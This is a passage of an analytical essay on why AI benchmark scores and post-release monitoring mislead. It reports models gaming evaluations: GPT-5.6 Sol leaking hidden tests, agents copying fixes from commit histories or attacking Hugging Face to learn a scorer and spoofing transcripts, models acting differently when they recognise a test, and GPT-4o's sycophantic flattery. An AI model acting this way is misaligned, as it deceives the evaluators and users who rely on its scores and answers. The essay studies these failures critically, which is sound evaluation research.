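Faulty items and contamination can reinforce each other. When a test requires a name that the problem doesn't state, a model that remembers the original fix passes where a capable programmer who has never seen it fails. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best models had gained in six months, although earlier models may have solved some of them too.

OpenAI then looked for contamination directly. It gave GPT-5 the description, tests and reference solution for each problem, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answers. For some problems, Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini reproduced a description and its fix from the problem's ID alone.

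This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. It doesn't show how much of their scores came from memory, because a model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, and concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement. That may be right for the last few points, but the audit doesn't separate the effects of memory and skill.

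### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The contamination check had found fewer and milder cases in that benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew this recommendation.

The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, and this review found 249 broken.

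These are 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 tasks, and OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is the minimum of 16.4%, not the more widely quoted 59.4%. The estimate for Pro is limited because the reviewers saw only flagged tasks. Reviewing a random sample of the other 445 as well could have shown how many broken tasks the filter missed and how often the reviewers would call an ordinary task broken.

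Some faults on Pro raise scores. When tests check too little of the requested feature, an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how many unfairly hard tasks the best model passed. Its score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks were sound and about 69 had tests that were too lenient, for a total of 551. Even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks whose main fault was supposed to make them unfairly hard. With the agents' count, the number is at least 26. A model can sometimes pass such a task by guessing what the tests require, but it might also remember the answer or find it somewhere.

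According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. This is gaming by the model rather than contamination, because the model finds the answer during the test. Removing the history from the test environment would prevent it.

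Broken tasks alone cannot explain the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. The best model passed about 417 more tasks at the end than at the beginning. Even if all 249 broken tasks had changed from a fail to a pass, at least 168 of the additional passes would be on tasks the audit considered sound or never examined, an improvement of 35 percentage points on those tasks. Memory and copying may account for part of that improvement.

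### Three time horizons for one model

Gaming has an especially large effect on the *time horizon*, which measures how long a task a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, records how long skilled people take on each of its tasks, most of which involve software. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can be written as

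P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time people need to complete a task, and β measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, not that the model works for two hours.

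In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

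| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

An invented example shows how much the scoring rule can change a model's time horizon, the task length at which its fitted success curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks. In ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, it succeeds without cheating four times, cheats three times and fails three times. Counting the cheats as failures gives a 40% success rate on the long tasks and a horizon of about 10 hours. Leaving them out gives a rate of four out of seven, or 57%, and a horizon of 24 hours. Counting them as successes gives a rate of 70% and a horizon of 91 hours.

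Only three attempts changed, but the horizon grew ninefold. With a 70% success rate on the longest tasks, the curve falls to 50% only well past them. Counting cheats as successes also flattens the curve, so it takes many more doublings of task length to reach 50%. The horizon is then an extrapolation to tasks longer than any tested.

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several long tasks, and long tasks determine the top of the curve. This is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Excluding these attempts also assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

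METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures. This suits someone who wants to know how much useful work the model will do, because an answer obtained by cheating is not useful work. But it may underestimate what the model could do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

The range from 11.3 to 270 hours spans a factor of about 24, or 4.6 doublings. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the choice of scoring rule can change the measured horizon as much as about 600 days of progress would.

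METR's cheating count also includes only the cheating it detected, and the rate can change with the wording of the instructions. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety has built a benchmark, CheatBench, to measure cheating. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, with Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Most of this cheating is much milder than the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but the rates differ so much that a loophole in a benchmark raises some models' scores more than others, which can change their ranking.

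### Models that recognise a test

A model can also make a test uninformative by recognising it. This matters most for tests of behaviour, because a model that behaves well only when it thinks somebody is checking will score well. The effect is closest to gaming by the model, although it doesn't require any plan to deceive.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published the results of training meant to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions by o3 in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but during the training the model's written reasoning increasingly mentioned that it might be in a test. The researchers also found causal evidence that recognising a test made covert actions less likely, so they could not rule out that this recognition explained part of the improvement.

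Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 8%. If training raises recognition to 90%, the measured rate will fall eightfold to 1%, although the model still acts covertly 10% of the time in real use.

Written reasoning gives testers some idea of how often this happens, but only when the model writes down its suspicion. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment. METR was reassured that the model's bad behaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI could also detect something worse. It would worry if a later model showed much less bad behaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection, as some models trained against monitors have.

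### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had two scores on it, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both came from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, and used the same unpublished set of games. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that passes each game's state to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

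According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
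|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores are each the best of six, and they come from different effort levels. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, because the model didn't have to work out the game again before each move.

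OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness at the time deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with summaries.

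OpenAI has a reasonable case for the higher score. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its own products keep that reasoning, so a harness that deletes it tests the model under conditions few users will meet. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because every model gets the same simple interface. It now publishes both scores with clear labels, which seems the best solution because they measure different things.

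OpenAI gave the 99.9% figure in its launch announcement. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, many reports, including TNW's own, compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. The fair comparison is between the two Standard scores, 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, but unlike 99.9%, a score of 62.7% leaves room for further progress. Although the 99.9% score is correct, publicising the result from the more favourable setup is selection by the developer.

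The percentage is also easy to misread because it reflects how few moves a model needs compared with people, rather than the share of games completed. ARC Prize says people can solve all of the games, yet OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

### Submitting many versions

A developer can also raise a score by entering several models and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues documented this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, a site that rates models by having users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Some companies could test several versions privately and withhold the weaker results. The researchers identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4.

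Choosing the highest-rated of several model versions is an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law, as is picking the best-scoring of 20 checkpoints. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release would gradually remove this error if the released version's rating used only those votes.

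Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the voting data, while 83 models with public weights shared 29.7%. In one experiment, training on this data raised performance on Arena-style questions by up to 112% in relative terms. A model tuned this way may have become generally better or may have learned what Arena's users like, and ratings from those same users can't distinguish the two.

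### Why people still use benchmarks

Scores can still be useful. People could find and count the mistakes in SWE-bench, which is an advantage over judging models by impressions. Finding such mistakes is also getting easier because AI agents can now run the tests and read the code. But a correction can be incomplete. SWE-bench Verified still contained mistakes, even though it was a corrected version of an earlier benchmark and three experts had approved each of its problems.

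Keeping test items private protects against contamination. In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers mark the answers. This costs more than running automatic tests and makes faulty items harder for outsiders to find. Private items also don't stop a model from exploiting the test environment, or a developer from choosing a favourable harness, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show.

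A small difference between two scores is weak evidence that one model is better, even when every item is sound. If two models answer 500 questions each and score 80% and 82%, the gap is smaller than its standard error of about 2.5 points, assuming independent errors. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the articles used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also cite a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 popular benchmarks, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well.

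Agreement between independent measures is the strongest defence against a misleading score, because different tests are unlikely to share the same faults. METR relied on such agreement when it assessed Sol. None of its three time-horizon estimates was reliable, but other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, so METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Some of the supporting scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve the report before publication. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that such an arrangement isn't robust oversight.

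METR's time-horizon estimates show that a trend can be more reliable than the individual numbers behind it. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time changed less, from 165 to 131 days. The times humans need for the tasks were a particular weakness, because METR had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

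In the blog analysis *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the uncertainty in human times matters. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the difference between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, as expected, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. The check doesn't cover errors that grow over time. If the people who did the harder tasks were also more skilled, or if newer models cheat more, the trend could be wrong as well.

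Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time for the horizon can therefore hide changes in how fast models are improving.

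Measures from real work agree less well with the benchmarks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026. The comparison is imperfect because employees choose which tasks to give an AI, and an extrapolation can fail even when the measurements behind it are sound. But Naam's explanation is plausible: benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and much real work has no such test.

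In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure. METR has started to include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful.

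## Incident reports from systems in use

Developers know the answers to benchmark questions, but once a model is in use, nobody checks most of its answers. Companies therefore often discover that a measure is misleading only because a user or an employee notices something odd. Sometimes the company then publishes an account of what it had been monitoring and what it missed.

### The update that flattered users

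On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it supported delusions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

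OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before release. The offline tests and the A/B test generally looked good. The offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Expert testers who talked to the model didn't explicitly report sycophancy, but some disliked the change in tone and some said the model felt slightly off. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems.

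OpenAI had good numbers and a vague warning from a few people. It relied on the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 30% of the total, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.76 to 0.55. If feedback's share rises to 60% and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer has the higher total, 0.70 to 0.52.

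This also made the A/B test a poor check, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings. The test may well have shown correctly that people liked the new version, since those who tried it did seem to like it, but people can like an answer that doesn't serve them well. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first statement on the episode, in which the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

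OpenAI clearly intended its models not to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has an entire section against sycophancy.

The cause is less certain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. It didn't publish a comparison with a model trained on the same update without the user-feedback reward, which would have tested the explanation directly. A rival explanation is that the model's hidden instructions caused the flattery. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the instructions from before and after the rollback, and to have found differences that could have had this effect. OpenAI's first fix was to change those instructions, which suggests that instructions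 can reduce sycophancy, but not that they caused it.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including personality and reliability issues, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, add a trial phase for volunteers, give more weight to hands-on testing and publish fuller release notes. It announced these changes within a week of starting the rollback, too soon to know whether they would work.

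### A reward for goblins

A year later, people reading the model's answers were again the first to notice a problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the model's habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Unlike an ordinary fault, the habit did not show up as a collapsing test score or a spike in a training metric.

OpenAI began to investigate after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem alarming, because a rare word can become 2.75 times as common and still be rare.

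ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in one of the personalities users could choose. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its mentions per response were about 78 times as high as elsewhere. An average over all traffic can easily hide a habit this concentrated.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with those words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets. That reward applied only under the Nerdy personality, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. According to OpenAI, training spread the habit, partly because some of the model's own answers became examples for later training. A search of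 GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

This account is more convincing than the one for GPT-4o, because OpenAI identified a particular reward and checked what it favoured, but the check wasn't an experiment. Answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers and scoring them again would separate the two effects.

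OpenAI removed the reward, filtered creature words out of the training data and retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4, though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction in Codex, the company's coding tool, telling the model not to mention them.

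### Agents that studied the scorer

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 began in ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skill in which a scoring program decides whether an attempt counts as a success. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept cheats.

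According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Replacing the questions would make stolen answers useless, but an agent that understands the scorer may still be able to get credit for any task without doing it.

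A high score would not have exposed the attack, because agents that succeeded legitimately would also score highly. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its incident report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Even the records of what the agents did needed checking. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR found spoofing in 7% of the transcripts it examined.

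This case has better evidence than a company's account of its own failure. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what its report notes. But the investigators depended on OpenAI for access, and a judgement about what the agents were trying to do is an inference from their messages and reasoning.

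Six days was also too short to establish the cause. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address it. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### When every number looks normal

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes a definition for failures that monitoring doesn't reveal. A failing system is "evaluation-blind" if every measurement in use stays within the range it takes when the system is healthy. The blindness is *incidental* if some available measurement would have revealed the failure but nobody was using it, and *structural* if no function of the available signals could have revealed it.

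This distinction is useful because the remedies differ. The GPT-4o case looks incidental, since OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy and later decided to. But the definition is hard to apply here, because the expert testers' unease might count as a measurement. If it does, the system wasn't blind, and the failure was in how OpenAI weighed the evidence.

Bajaj classified 36 public incidents and counted 19 (53%) as silent, meaning that no alarm went off and someone found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. All five evaluation failures were silent, but this is not a finding because Bajaj defines that class as silent. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, which is more informative.

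The 53% is not a reliable estimate for AI systems in general. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone, and a second person checked 20 of them, only for the type of failure. The sources include court documents and regulatory filings, which are more likely to record serious harm. They also include the inquiry into Horizon, a Post Office accounting system from 1999 that was not a language model and led to wrongful prosecutions in Britain.

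Some of the paper's other cases are weaker than they appear. Its main example from training is a bug in the software library TRL that supposedly corrupted gradients while the loss and reward looked normal. According to the paper, the faulty code used an average over the whole sequence where it should have used a separate ratio for each token. But the title the paper gives for the fix describes the opposite change, from the per-token ratio to the sequence average. Such a bug is plausible, but this description can't establish what went wrong.

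Bajaj also cites, as an empirical case, a simulation from Pandey's *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026). In it, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of a system's outputs collapsed. Pandey held accuracy in that range on purpose and lists the lack of production data as a limitation. The simulation illustrates how accuracy could fail to reveal a collapse, but it can't show that this happened in a real system.

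Pandey's figures contain a good example of a misleading number, though not the one Bajaj cites. Pandey recommends watching *normalised* entropy, here entropy divided by the maximum possible for the number of categories in use. The last column of the table converts it back into ordinary entropy.

| Week | Output categories | Accuracy | Normalised entropy | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.965 | 4.2 |
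| 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.973 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.867 | 1.4 |

Between weeks 1 and 4, the system lost 12 of its 20 categories, but normalised entropy rose slightly. Dividing entropy by the maximum for the eight remaining categories hid the loss. A count of the categories would have revealed it.

### Checks that checked nothing

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines a personal assistant in daily use that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. In eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures during which every automatic indicator stayed normal for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks by the end of the study.

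In one failure, a logging fault put error messages into a language model's input where news and notes should have been. The model used them to write a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system, with every component working as designed, sent it to the user as a routine report.

The checks themselves also failed. One program counted failed checks but ignored crashed ones, so it would report no failures after 80 passes and 20 crashes. In another, 67 checks ran an empty piece of code for months and passed every time, because the program read their instructions from the wrong field. Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking a rule and seeing that its check still passed. The same kind of test would have exposed the misplaced probe in Zhou and Tao's experiment.

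A person reading the output found about 70% of the failures. The automatic tests found almost none, because Wu included only failures that went unnoticed for a while, which excluded any that a test caught immediately. The 70% is therefore a share of the failures that had already got past the tests. It also comes from one system, whose owner designed it, classified its failures with an AI assistant and wrote the paper with the same assistant's help.

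Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them. In 13 of the 15 cases, the checks added afterwards would block at least half of failures of the same kind. This sort of monitoring is good at preventing repeats, but the first occurrence usually involved something nobody had thought to measure.

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of failures in the services that run language models, explains why published reports give a distorted picture. A crash sets off an alarm that engineers investigate, but a wrong answer returned with the normal success code sets off no alarm and is less likely to be reported. If a service had 100 failures of each kind, and 90 of the crashes but only 10 of the wrong answers were publicly reported, wrong answers would make up 10% of the reported failures but half of the actual failures.

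Bias in Bajaj's sample could make the 53% figure too low, because many silent failures never come to light, or too high, because a failure that goes unnoticed for months has more time to cause the kind of harm that ends up in court.

The same problem affects a remedy that Bajaj proposes, a "failure budget" that sets the highest acceptable number of failures per 1,000 requests, with serious ones counting for more. A service that detects fewer of its failures appears to use less of its budget. In one example, a credit service with a budget of one point per 1,000 requests records failures worth five points in 100,000 requests, which is 5% of the budget (the paper prints 50%). If the service detects only one failure in 25, and those it misses are equally serious, it has actually used 125%.

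### How little is measured after release

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes best practices, validated methods and common terms for such monitoring as "nascent". Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

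They divide monitoring into six areas: whether the system still does its job, whether the service runs consistently, how the system affects its users, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on people. Companies have long experience checking that a service runs consistently, because ordinary software needs this too. Such checks would not have helped with GPT-4o's flattery, since a flattering answer can arrive as quickly and reliably as an honest one.

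The other areas lack basic tools. The unsolved problems Rao and colleagues list include detecting gradual changes in behaviour, recording feedback between people and AI systems, identifying deceptive behaviour and finding measures of benefit to people. Practitioners also disagree about how often to monitor and how much of the monitoring to automate. The report is based on expert opinion, not a survey of what companies do, so it can't be used to estimate what share of systems in use have adequate monitoring.

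Rao and colleagues also found that organisations share too little information about incidents, and that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. A field study could show how common a problem is, which incident reports can't. If people read 1,000 answers chosen at random and find sycophancy in ten, they can estimate a rate of 1%, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The sample would include answers that nobody complained about and answers that users rated highly.
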